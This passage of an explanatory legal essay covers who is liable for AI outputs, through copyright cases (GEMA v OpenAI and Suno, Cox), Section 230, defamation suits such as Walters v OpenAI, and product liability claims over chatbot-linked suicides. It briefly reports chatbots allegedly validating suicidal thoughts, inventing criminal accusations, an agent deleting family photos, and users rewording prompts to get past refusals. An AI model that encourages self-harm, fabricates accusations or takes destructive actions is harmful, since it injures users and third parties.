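| Repaints the waves by hand and puts the image in a comic with original text | The repainted waves, the text and the arrangement of the pages | The parts of the image that the user left alone |

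The first two users get the same result despite the difference in their work. The second user might win in Beijing with good records and would benefit if Allen won in Colorado. A user who told an AI agent to write and test the 300 prompts would have a much weaker claim in either place, because the agent would have made the kind of choices that impressed the court in *Li v. Liu*.

A second American lawsuit concerns the third level. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset and had an AI tool render it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result in December 2023 because the system had decided how to combine the two images, and Sahni sued in May 2026. According to IP & Media Law Updates, his facts may be stronger than Allen's because he started with his own photograph, which remains visible in the result. *Rose Enigma* seems to help him, but he may gain little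 beyond the photograph he already owns, because choosing a famous painter's style is closer to an idea than to expression.

### What the terms of service transfer

Many users assume that they own their outputs because of the developer's terms of service. In 2025, OpenAI's terms provided that the user owns the output and assigned to the user "all our right, title, and interest, if any". Anthropic's consumer terms contained a similar assignment, also qualified by "if any". Midjourney told users that they owned their images as far as the law allowed, with exceptions such as a requirement that larger companies buy a more expensive plan.

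The words "if any" matter because a company can only transfer rights it has. Almost no developer could pass the lion's share test for the output of a general-purpose model, and a developer that is not the author has no copyright to assign. The user and the developer can't create a copyright by contract either, because copyright comes from a statute that requires an author, and a contract generally can't bind outsiders the way copyright does.

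A café that generates its logo with a chatbot can rely on the developer's terms of service if the developer later claims the logo. It has no such agreement with a rival café, and no copyright claim if the rival copies the logo for a poster. Trade mark law may still help if customers already associate the logo with the first café. A designer who sells AI-generated logos and promises clients full copyright may be promising a right that doesn't exist.

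OpenAI also warned in its terms that other users might receive similar output, and that the assignment did not cover those users' output. Two customers who type the same request could each receive nearly the same lighthouse and the same contractual assurance of ownership, but neither could stop the other from using their version.

### Inventions

Patent law also requires a human, but it requires a different contribution. Thaler had applied for patents on a drink container and an emergency light, naming another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be human because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual". The Supreme Court declined to hear that case as well. As JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection* notes, Thaler had credited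 only the AI in both disputes, so neither court had to decide how much a person must contribute.

In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office said that a person who used AI could be an inventor if they contributed significantly to the invention, a test borrowed from the rules for joint inventors. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and decided that the test does not apply when one person works with an AI system, because the system is a tool, like laboratory equipment, and cannot be a joint inventor. The office now asks whether the person conceived the invention, which means having a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing.

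A chemist who designs a molecule and has an AI system check it has clearly conceived the solution. A chemist who asks the system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein has stated a problem and may not have conceived the solution. This second chemist's position resembles Allen's, but the patent application may well succeed, because the Patent Office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors and does not routinely ask to see their prompts. A challenge is more likely to come years later, when the chemist sues a competitor whose lawyers ask who thought of the molecule.

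## Who answers for a copied or false output

A café that owns no copyright in its AI-generated logo can still face a claim from an artist whose drawing the logo copies. The café made new copies when it printed the logo on its cups, so it can face that claim however the chatbot produced the image. It is less clear who made the first copy, which appeared on the screen, because the café typed the request but the developer trained the model that generated the picture.

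### Who presses the button

In the United States, a direct infringer is liable even without knowing that a copy infringes. Taken literally, this rule would make every company whose equipment handles the copy liable, so courts also require volitional conduct, meaning the act that directly causes the copy to be made.

The requirement that direct infringement involve "some element of volition or causation" comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a federal case in California. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic, posted church writings to an online discussion group. Netcom connected the bulletin board he used to the internet, and its computers copied his posts automatically, as they copied everything else. The court held that merely running a system that someone else used to make copies did not meet the requirement.

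In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit applied this idea to Cablevision, a cable company that planned to let customers record programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home. The judges held that the customer, who picked the programme and pressed the button, made the copy, even though Cablevision's machines stored it. They compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopier, and they distinguished commanding a machine from asking an employee to operate one. Cablevision did choose which channels to carry, but the judges considered that too remote from the copying of any particular programme. They noted that it had much more control over its video-on-demand service, for which it picked the individual programmes.

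The Supreme Court did not rule on the volitional conduct requirement in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), though it could have. Aereo let each subscriber use a tiny antenna in a warehouse and streamed whatever broadcast the subscriber selected. Six justices held that Aereo itself performed the programmes publicly, mainly because it closely resembled the cable systems Congress meant to cover in 1976. They added that a user's part in operating the equipment and selecting the content might matter with other technologies. Justice Scalia, dissenting with two colleagues, would have asked who chose the content. Customers choose it at a copy shop, whereas a video-on-demand company chooses which films to stock. He thought Aereo was like a copy shop that also gave its customers a library card. Lower courts have kept the requirement since then.

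Someone who asks a chatbot for a song's lyrics seems to trigger the copying much as Cablevision's customers did. The user names the song, the system responds automatically, and nobody at the developer sees the request. An article in the National Law Review argues on similar grounds that the end user might be directly liable.

A photocopier customer brings the book, but a chatbot user supplies only a song's title, and the lyrics come from a model that the developer trained on them. Disney and Universal made a similar point when they sued Midjourney in June 2025 and compared its image generator to a vending machine, which the owner fills even though the customer presses the button. The comparison has limits, because a developer that trains a model on billions of pages does not select a song the way a film service selects a film, and developers usually try to stop their models from repeating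 training material.

A user can receive a copy without asking for one. Suppose someone requests a sad song about winter and gets three verses of an existing song. Cablevision's customers knew which programme they were recording, but this user did not choose which song the system copied. Calling the user the copier would make them strictly liable for bad luck, while the developer at least decided what to train on and how thoroughly to filter the results.

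American judges have let claims over outputs proceed without settling who answers for them. News publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian developer, over its Command models, which can look up articles while answering a question. Loeb & Loeb (2025) report that some responses copied articles verbatim and others gave summaries that could substitute for them. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the direct infringement claim over the summaries. Judge Sidney Stein had recently allowed a similar claim against OpenAI over plot summaries, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). In December, Stein ruled that the publisher Ziff Davis could also bring a claim based on ChatGPT's outputs (Barry Sookman, 2025).

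In all these rulings, the judge had to assume the publishers' or authors' allegations were true. The arguments over summaries were mainly about how closely an output must resemble the original, and only incidentally about who produced it. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have finally decided whether the developer or the user supplies the volition when a short prompt yields a protected work. If a court does decide this, Cohere's lookup feature may be easier to classify than a model working from its training alone, because fetching a particular article for the user looks more like video on demand.

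### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court has ruled directly on who answers for copied output. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Rolf Zuckowski's "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". The Munich Regional Court I ruled on 11 November 2025 in a judgment published as LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

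GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus and the first and second verses. ChatGPT did not search the web, so the words had to come from the model. It returned recognisable lyrics, usually with mistakes.

OpenAI argued that only the user makes the copy, because the user's prompt largely determines the output and starts the automatic process. It also accused GEMA of provoking the outputs. GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts several times, and for some of the tests they had set up custom assistants whose instructions described the assistants as experts who knew every song lyric and could reproduce it in full.

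Under German law, the person who controls the act of copying is liable for it, a principle that comes from criminal law. The judges held that OpenAI had this control because it selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them, and was responsible for the models' design and the resulting memorisation. The prompts were simple and did not dictate any content, and the judges held that merely triggering a copy with a prompt does not make the user the copier. German courts treat the user of an online radio recorder as the person who makes the recording, but the judges said that OpenAI's models were not recording devices.

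The judges accepted that control could pass to a user who provokes an output, but they did not define provocation. They found none here, despite the instructions to the custom assistants, so the exception did not help OpenAI and is only a possibility so far.

OpenAI had a lot to gain from showing that ChatGPT's users made the copies. German law lets individuals make some copies for private use, but a company cannot rely on this exception. Some of the copying might therefore have been lawful if users had done it. OpenAI would still have faced GEMA's separate claim that it had made the lyrics available to the public, which GEMA also won.

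The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI also had to disclose its related revenue and pay damages, in an amount not yet set. The judges saw no need to refer the case to the European Court of Justice, although a Hungarian case raising related questions was already pending there (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, 2025). OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to MME (2026). The appeal was still pending on 19 August 2026, when the law firm Simmons & Simmons published *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

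The judgment doesn't make it safe for users to publish whatever they receive. In *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the law firm CMS warns that a user who publishes an unchecked output may also face claims. The café would still be responsible for the image on its cups, even if a Munich court held the developer responsible for the image on the screen.

### 176 identical prompts

The same chamber of the Munich court tested the limits of its reasoning on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American music-generation company. The case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". LG München I (2026) records that GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's original lyrics and title, with a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They entered the same prompt 4 to 176 times per song, and GEMA said it selected the output that showed the infringement most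 vividly.

According to CMS, Suno argued that the outputs came mainly from GEMA's own prompts. This argument was stronger than OpenAI's, since GEMA had supplied the actual words, but the judges still found that GEMA had not provoked the outputs. The prompts contained no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, so the music had come from Suno's model. Repeating the same prompt did not steer the result either, because each run began from the same instructions. The judges contrasted this with changing a prompt several times to push the output in a particular direction.

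The US Copyright Office reasoned similarly when it compared repeated prompting to re-rolling dice. It does not credit a user who cannot control the output as its author, and the Munich court, it seems, would not blame that user for copying. The two approaches may diverge when a user keeps revising the prompt. The Copyright Office still would not normally treat the user as the author, but the Munich judges might find that the user had taken control of the copying. That user could be blamed for a copied song without having any rights in an original one.

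The court arguably gave too little weight to selection. Someone who runs a prompt 176 times and keeps the version that sounds most like "Atemlos" knows what they are looking for, even if they can't make any single attempt succeed. In considering whether Suno had communicated the songs to the public, the judges noted that it had about 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024. Even a rare match can therefore reach many people. This reach is a good reason to hold the developer responsible for its overall rate of copying, but it is weak evidence of who controlled a particular copy.

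Suno had trained its model in the United States, so the judges considered American law too. They concluded that Suno would be a direct infringer there because of its "material contribution" to the outputs. American courts may disagree, since they have usually considered material contribution when deciding whether someone is secondarily liable for another person's copying.

The High Court in London had taken a similar view of trade marks a week before the OpenAI judgment. Some pictures from early versions of Stability AI's image generator carried a version of Getty Images' watermark. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the judge held Stability, not the users who had written the prompts, responsible for the watermarks.

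### Reaching the developer through the user

If an American court decides that the user made the copy, the copyright owner can still try to hold the developer secondarily liable. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains the two ways to do this. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Contributory liability covers those who help or encourage infringement, but the Supreme Court has narrowed it considerably.

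In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios tried to hold Sony liable for infringing copies people made with its Betamax video recorder. Some owners did make such copies, but many recorded broadcasts to watch later, which the Supreme Court considered lawful. It held that Sony was not liable for selling a device "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". In *Grokster* (2005), the Court ruled against a company that distributed file-sharing software. The software also had lawful uses, but the company had actively encouraged infringement, for example by marketing itself to users of Napster, a service known for pirated music.

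Many lower courts had held companies liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. This theory led to a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers had illegally shared music. Cox received at least 163,148 notices of infringement in two years but cut off only 32 subscribers for it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*.

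The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment in *Cox v. Sony* on 25 March 2026. Justice Thomas wrote that contributory liability requires intent, which a copyright owner can show only if the company induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but objected that the majority had closed off other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting, without a good explanation. JD Supra's *ISPs Off the Hook* reports that on 6 April the Court threw out a $46.7 million verdict against a Texas internet provider and told the lower court to reconsider the case.

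The *Cox* ruling weakens an argument that copyright owners had only recently begun to win against AI developers. Eight music publishers sued Anthropic over lyrics that Claude produced. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that a California judge dismissed their secondary liability claims in March 2025 because they had alleged only that unidentified users might request lyrics. In October she let a revised version proceed because, according to Loeb & Loeb, the publishers had now plausibly alleged that Anthropic knowingly allowed Claude to output lyrics and profited from it. After *Cox*, knowingly allowing the output would not be enough for contributory liability.

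A vicarious claim doesn't depend on intent. The appeals court rejected that claim against Cox because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court did not review that part of the case. Many chatbot users also pay a flat fee, or nothing. A developer that charges by the amount of text generated earns money from each copied verse, but it would earn the same from an original verse of the same length. A copyright owner would have a stronger claim with evidence that people subscribe because the system copies.

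Secondary liability also requires that a user infringed. Copyright owners often rely on tests by their own investigators, but an owner arguably cannot infringe its own copyright by asking for a copy. Judge McMahon allowed the secondary claims against Cohere to proceed even though the publishers' examples came from their investigators. A trial court may eventually want evidence about ordinary users, however, and some of those users will have a fair use defence. Someone who looks up a verse to settle an argument may not have infringed, and the developer cannot be secondarily liable for a lawful copy.

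*Cox* still leaves some room for claims. A developer that advertised its image generator as a way to get free pictures of Darth Vader would be vulnerable under *Grokster*. Frankfurt Kurnit think the majority's approach can also reach companies that do more than passively provide a service, and they discuss a May 2026 ruling about a purpose-built tool in a case against NVIDIA. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) nonetheless expects *Cox* to have profound implications for generative AI companies.

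*Cox* protects companies from liability for other people's copying but not for their own, so it now matters more whether the user or the developer makes the copy. If the user makes it, a developer that merely knew about the copying will probably not be liable. A developer that makes the copy itself is liable without any proof of intent.

### False statements and Section 230

Who created the content also matters when an output is false, because Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a reviewer posts a lie about a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the reviewer but generally not the review site. The section doesn't apply to copyright claims, so it did not help Cohere or Anthropic.

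The protection covers only other people's content. A service loses it for anything it is responsible for creating or developing, even "in part". The leading case on this is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that matched people looking to share a home. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and let them search by these criteria. It also had an open comment box, where some users expressed racial or religious preferences.

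The Ninth Circuit held that a service develops unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com was therefore not protected for the questions it had written and made users answer, but it was protected for the comments box, where it had simply invited users to write something. Roommates.com still won the case in 2012, when the same court held that housing discrimination law didn't cover the choice of a roommate.

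For AI, this test depends on where the falsehood came from. A search engine that displays an excerpt from a web page reproduces someone else's words, and courts have protected Google even when an automatic excerpt was misleading. A chatbot that accurately summarises a false newspaper story has added little to the falsehood, so its developer has a reasonable argument for protection. But if the chatbot adds a false criminal conviction to an accurate story, nobody else supplied the damaging part. A developer could reply that every output derives from other people's text and the user's prompt. This seems weak, because the same could be said of most newspaper columns, and their publishers are still responsible for them.

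Justice Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing that AI-generated text would probably fall outside Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section, have also said that it should not cover generative AI. Neither view binds a court. European law similarly protects companies that store information for their users, but the Munich judges denied Suno that protection because they regarded the songs as Suno's own content.

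User input can help a developer's defence. If a user tells a chatbot to write that a named dentist is a fraud, the user has supplied the accusation and the system only the wording. Section 230 also protects users who pass on other people's content, so someone who innocently reposts a false claim that a chatbot made up might have a better defence than the chatbot's developer. That defence would be much weaker if the user had asked the chatbot for the claim.

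### Walters v. OpenAI and later defamation cases

Even if Section 230 does not apply, a defamation case over a chatbot's answer is not easy to win. The plaintiff must usually show that someone else received a false statement of fact and that the publisher was at fault. A private person must usually prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

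Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. When he gave it a link instead, it first replied that it could not open it, then produced a summary in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and never published it.

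OpenAI won the case on 19 May 2025 without relying on Section 230. Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court held that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, given the warnings he had seen and what he already knew. She also found no negligence, because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them, and Walters had not shown that a reasonable developer would have done more. In her view, holding a developer liable simply for releasing a system that sometimes makes mistakes would amount to strict liability. Walters was a public figure and could not prove actual malice. He also accepted that the statement had not harmed him.

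The facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI, because the only person who read the output was a sceptical journalist who had the real complaint. The ruling comes from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning about warnings would also be harder to apply to someone who believes an answer, especially if the developer advertises its system as a reliable source of information.

In 2025, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, brought a case that is harder for a developer to defend. It alleged that an AI-written summary at the top of Google's search results falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. A person who searches for a company's name has done nothing to encourage such a statement and may well believe it. Other disputes have ended before a court ruled on the output. Robby Starbuck, a conservative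 activist, sued Meta over its chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled in August 2025.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argues in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that a developer may be acting recklessly if someone alerts it to a specific false statement and it does nothing to stop its system from repeating the statement. On this approach, the developer's responsibility depends less on how much the original user contributed than on what the developer did after learning of the error. Walters had not asked OpenAI for a correction.

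German courts can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding it at fault. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary order against xAI after its chatbot Grok wrote on the social network X that taxpayers funded Campact, a campaigning group that relies on donations. But not every false output is unlawful in Germany. In the OpenAI case, the Munich judges rejected GEMA's further complaint that ChatGPT had attributed garbled lyrics to real songwriters. According to MME, they did not consider the errors a serious enough intrusion on the songwriters' rights.

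A user who repeats a false output can be liable in their own right, as lawyers have been for filing briefs with citations that a chatbot invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and did not accept trust in ChatGPT as an excuse. The lawyers had written little of the false material, but they had a duty to check what they signed.

### One answer and two prompts

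Suppose a chatbot gives a user the full lyrics of a recent pop song, followed by a false statement that the songwriter was convicted of stealing the tune. One user gets this answer by asking, "What are the words to this song, and who wrote it?" Another gets the same answer by pasting in half the lyrics, rewording the request until the chatbot supplies the rest, and telling it to add the claim about the conviction.

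| Test | Simple question | Provoking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| US volitional conduct | Unsettled, since the user named the song but the developer's model supplied the words | More likely the user, who worked to obtain a particular text |
| Control under the Munich rulings | The developer | Possibly the user |
| Contributory liability after *Cox* | The developer, only if the user infringed and it encouraged the copying or tailored its service to it | The same, but encouragement is harder to show if the system at first refused |
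| Section 230, for the false conviction | The developer is probably unprotected, because its system invented the conviction | The developer has a better claim to protection, because the user supplied the conviction |
| US defamation law | The developer may be liable if it was at fault and the user believed the answer | The user is liable if they pass it on, since they knew they had made it up |

The user bears more blame under nearly every test when their prompt provoked the answer, even though the two answers are identical. A court would therefore need to see the conversation as well as the output, and often only the user and the developer will have that conversation.

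Judges in Munich held in the OpenAI case that a model which has memorised lyrics already contains an unlawful copy of them, whether or not anyone prompts it to reproduce them. Under that ruling, the second user might be blamed for provoking the output, but the developer would still be liable for the copy in the model.

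## When an injury is the product's fault and when it is the user's

AI systems can cost a songwriter money by copying lyrics or damage someone's reputation by inventing a conviction, and families allege that they have also contributed to deaths. These families mostly rely on product liability law, which makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. The injured person doesn't need a contract with the maker, and bystanders can sue as well as customers.

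Product liability mainly covers bodily injury and property damage, and usually excludes purely financial loss. The stranger who lost a place in the Melbourne gym's queue would therefore probably have no product liability claim, however bad the agent's design was.

### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. The maker is liable even if its quality control was excellent. This category rarely fits AI, because copies of a model are normally identical, though a corrupted file or a failed update might qualify.

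A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. A chatbot's design includes its training data, how its developer trained it to respond to someone in distress, and any checks that keep children out.

A product can also be defective because it lacks adequate instructions or warnings. Liability for defective designs and inadequate warnings is called strict, but in many American states the claimant has to show, much as in a negligence case, that the maker could reasonably have done better.

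### Two tests for a bad design

The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits, and usually requires the claimant to identify a safer alternative that the maker could reasonably have used. Suppose a developer could make its chatbot end conversations about self-harm and connect the user to a crisis line. The change would cost $2 million a year and cut the expected harm from $10 million a year to $3 million. On those figures alone, a design without the change would fail the test, because $2 million would prevent $7 million of harm. But the change might also cut off nurses, novelists and people who feel better after talking. If a court valued that loss at more than $5 million a year, the original design would pass.

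Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The claimant does not need to propose an alternative design. California allows either this test or risk-utility. Since *Barker v. Lull* (1978), its version of risk-utility has favored claimants by requiring the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury.

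California courts reserve the consumer expectations test for dangers that people can judge from everyday experience. Jurors know that a car should not catch fire at a traffic light, but they may have no settled view of how a chatbot should behave after months of conversation with a lonely teenager. The developer's advertising could influence what they think a user was entitled to expect.

### How blame returns to the user

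A maker can blame an injury on the user's misuse of the product only if it could not reasonably have foreseen that misuse. People stand on kitchen chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair has to hold a standing adult even though its maker sold it as a seat. The maker is responsible for foreseeable misuse because it can correct the design once for everybody, while customers will go on making the same mistake.

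A developer's argument that the user misused the product weakens as the user does less, because there is less conduct to call misuse. Someone who spends an hour writing prompts to defeat a chatbot's safeguards has done something unusual, though perhaps still foreseeable. But if a user asks an agent to free up space on a laptop and it deletes the family photographs, the user has used the agent as its developer intended.

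Makers are also not usually liable for injuries caused by a change that someone else made to the product. A company that downloads a model and retrains it so that it stops refusing dangerous requests may take on the blame for what follows, whereas a user who types a one-line prompt has not changed the model.

A third argument is that the user ignored a warning. This holds only if the user had a chance to act on it. If an agent completes forty steps without pausing, a notice telling the user to check each deletion is little use. Many American courts also hold that a warning does not excuse a danger that a reasonable redesign would have removed.

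Even if these arguments fail as complete defences, the user's conduct can reduce what the maker pays. Under comparative fault, the jury divides responsibility by percentage. The jury has little to criticise in a user who made few decisions, but doing nothing can be careless if the user was supposed to be supervising. In 2025 a Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the fault for a fatal crash to a driver who had relied on Tesla's driver-assistance software. Doing less therefore reliably lowers the user's share only when the product does not call for supervision, or when supervision would not have helped.

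### Dividing $1 million

Suppose a homeowner lets an AI agent run the heating and ignores two alerts about a fault, and the resulting explosion injures a neighbour. The jury sets damages at $1 million and finds the homeowner 60% at fault and the agent's developer 40%. The homeowner has no money and no insurance.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The developer pays $400,000, and the neighbour never receives the other $600,000. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the whole $1 million from the developer. The developer may then claim $600,000 from the homeowner, but that claim is worthless.

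In California, liability is joint and several for economic losses such as medical bills, but only several for noneconomic losses such as pain. If $700,000 of $1 million in damages is economic, a developer 40% at fault owes the full $700,000 plus 40% of the remaining $300,000.

| Rule | Developer pays | Neighbour goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Several | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several | $1,000,000 | $0 |
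| California's combination | $820,000 | $180,000 |

If the homeowner had not ignored any alerts and the jury had put the homeowner's share of fault at 10%, the developer would owe $900,000 under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the developer would pay the full $1 million in both cases, because the homeowner's percentage would reduce what the developer pays only if the homeowner could pay.

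The result is harsher when the injured person is the user, because their share of the blame reduces what they can recover. In states with pure comparative fault, such as California, a homeowner with $1 million in damages who was 60% to blame for their own injuries would recover $400,000. Many other states give nothing to a claimant who was more than half at fault.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

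These rules apply only if the AI system is a product. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that some would call product liability law "highly punitive". American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, including in lawsuits that blamed video games and Dungeons & Dragons for deaths.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, began using Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. He became attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked before starting the company.

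Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), where she had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. Conway was not prepared to hold that the output was speech, and she separated the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed when deciding whether it was a product. Garcia objected to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but she also complained that the app did not check ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", so she treated the app as a product for claims based on those defects.

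The distinction between a product's design and its expression is easier to apply to age checks than to the model itself. A person writes a video game's script separately from its controls, but a chatbot's words come directly from its training. If a developer trains a model to agree with users and it then agrees with a suicidal user, the complaint concerns both design and expression.

The app also let users write descriptions of their own characters, so the developer might have been able to argue that a user had made the character that harmed him. Garcia alleged that even these characters relied mainly on the developer's programming and training data.

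Conway based the developer's duty of care on the allegation that, by releasing the app, it had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control. The developer owed this duty even though it did not have custody of the boy, as a hospital does of a patient. She also noted that a person who never reads a product's warning cannot blame an injury on its wording. But at the outset Garcia did not have to show that she usually heeded warnings, only allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger.

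The claims against Google survived partly because it had allegedly contributed the underlying model. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman thought this reasoning might apply to any developer that supplies a model for someone else's app.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents the ruling as part of a trend towards judging software by its design, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats whether the app is a product as unresolved. Conway answered that question for claims about design, but only in a preliminary ruling.

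### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods. They rely partly on the consumer expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

OpenAI responded that the harm resulted at least partly from Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). OpenAI's policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management,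 2025).

The claim that the use was "unforeseeable" is the least convincing part of this defence, because a company that prohibits a use has already thought of it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of its 800 million users each week. OpenAI has a better argument on causation, since a jury could find that Raine would have died even if he had used a differently designed chatbot, or none at all.

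On 3 February 2026, a California judge combined the Raine case with similar suits under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The initial twelve suits alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or worsened users' mental health (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The request to combine them described eight cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). A main issue the suits share is whether GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was defective. The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court appears to have held a trial on whether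 ChatGPT is defective.

One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. If the California court adopts Conway's distinction, a complaint about philosophical ideas will be weaker than one about the chatbot's failure to end the conversation or alert someone.

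In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce her anti-seizure medication before she died (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If so, her main contribution was to trust the answer. OpenAI could argue comparative fault on the ground that she should have asked a doctor, but it would struggle to show that a question about medication was an unforeseeable use.

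The user plays a much larger part in the injury when he attacks someone else. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Courts often find that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, unless it was the kind of harm the defendant should have guarded against. A federal judge in California has allowed a suit over a murder-suicide to proceed alongside a related state case (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fed a mentally ill man's delusions before he killed his mother and himself. OpenAI can blame the man but not his mother, who took no part in the conversations.

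Eight state attorneys general took a different approach when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it had advertised its products as safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had brought a similar suit in June. These claims focus on what the company told the public, so a particular user's misuse matters less.

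### The new European directive

European Union legislation has settled much of what American courts are still debating. The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, which according to its preamble includes AI systems, even those used over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, which might protect a volunteer project like the early OpenClaw.

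A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability it has to keep learning. The preamble counts some misuse as foreseeable, such as misuse by a child or by a machine operator who loses concentration.

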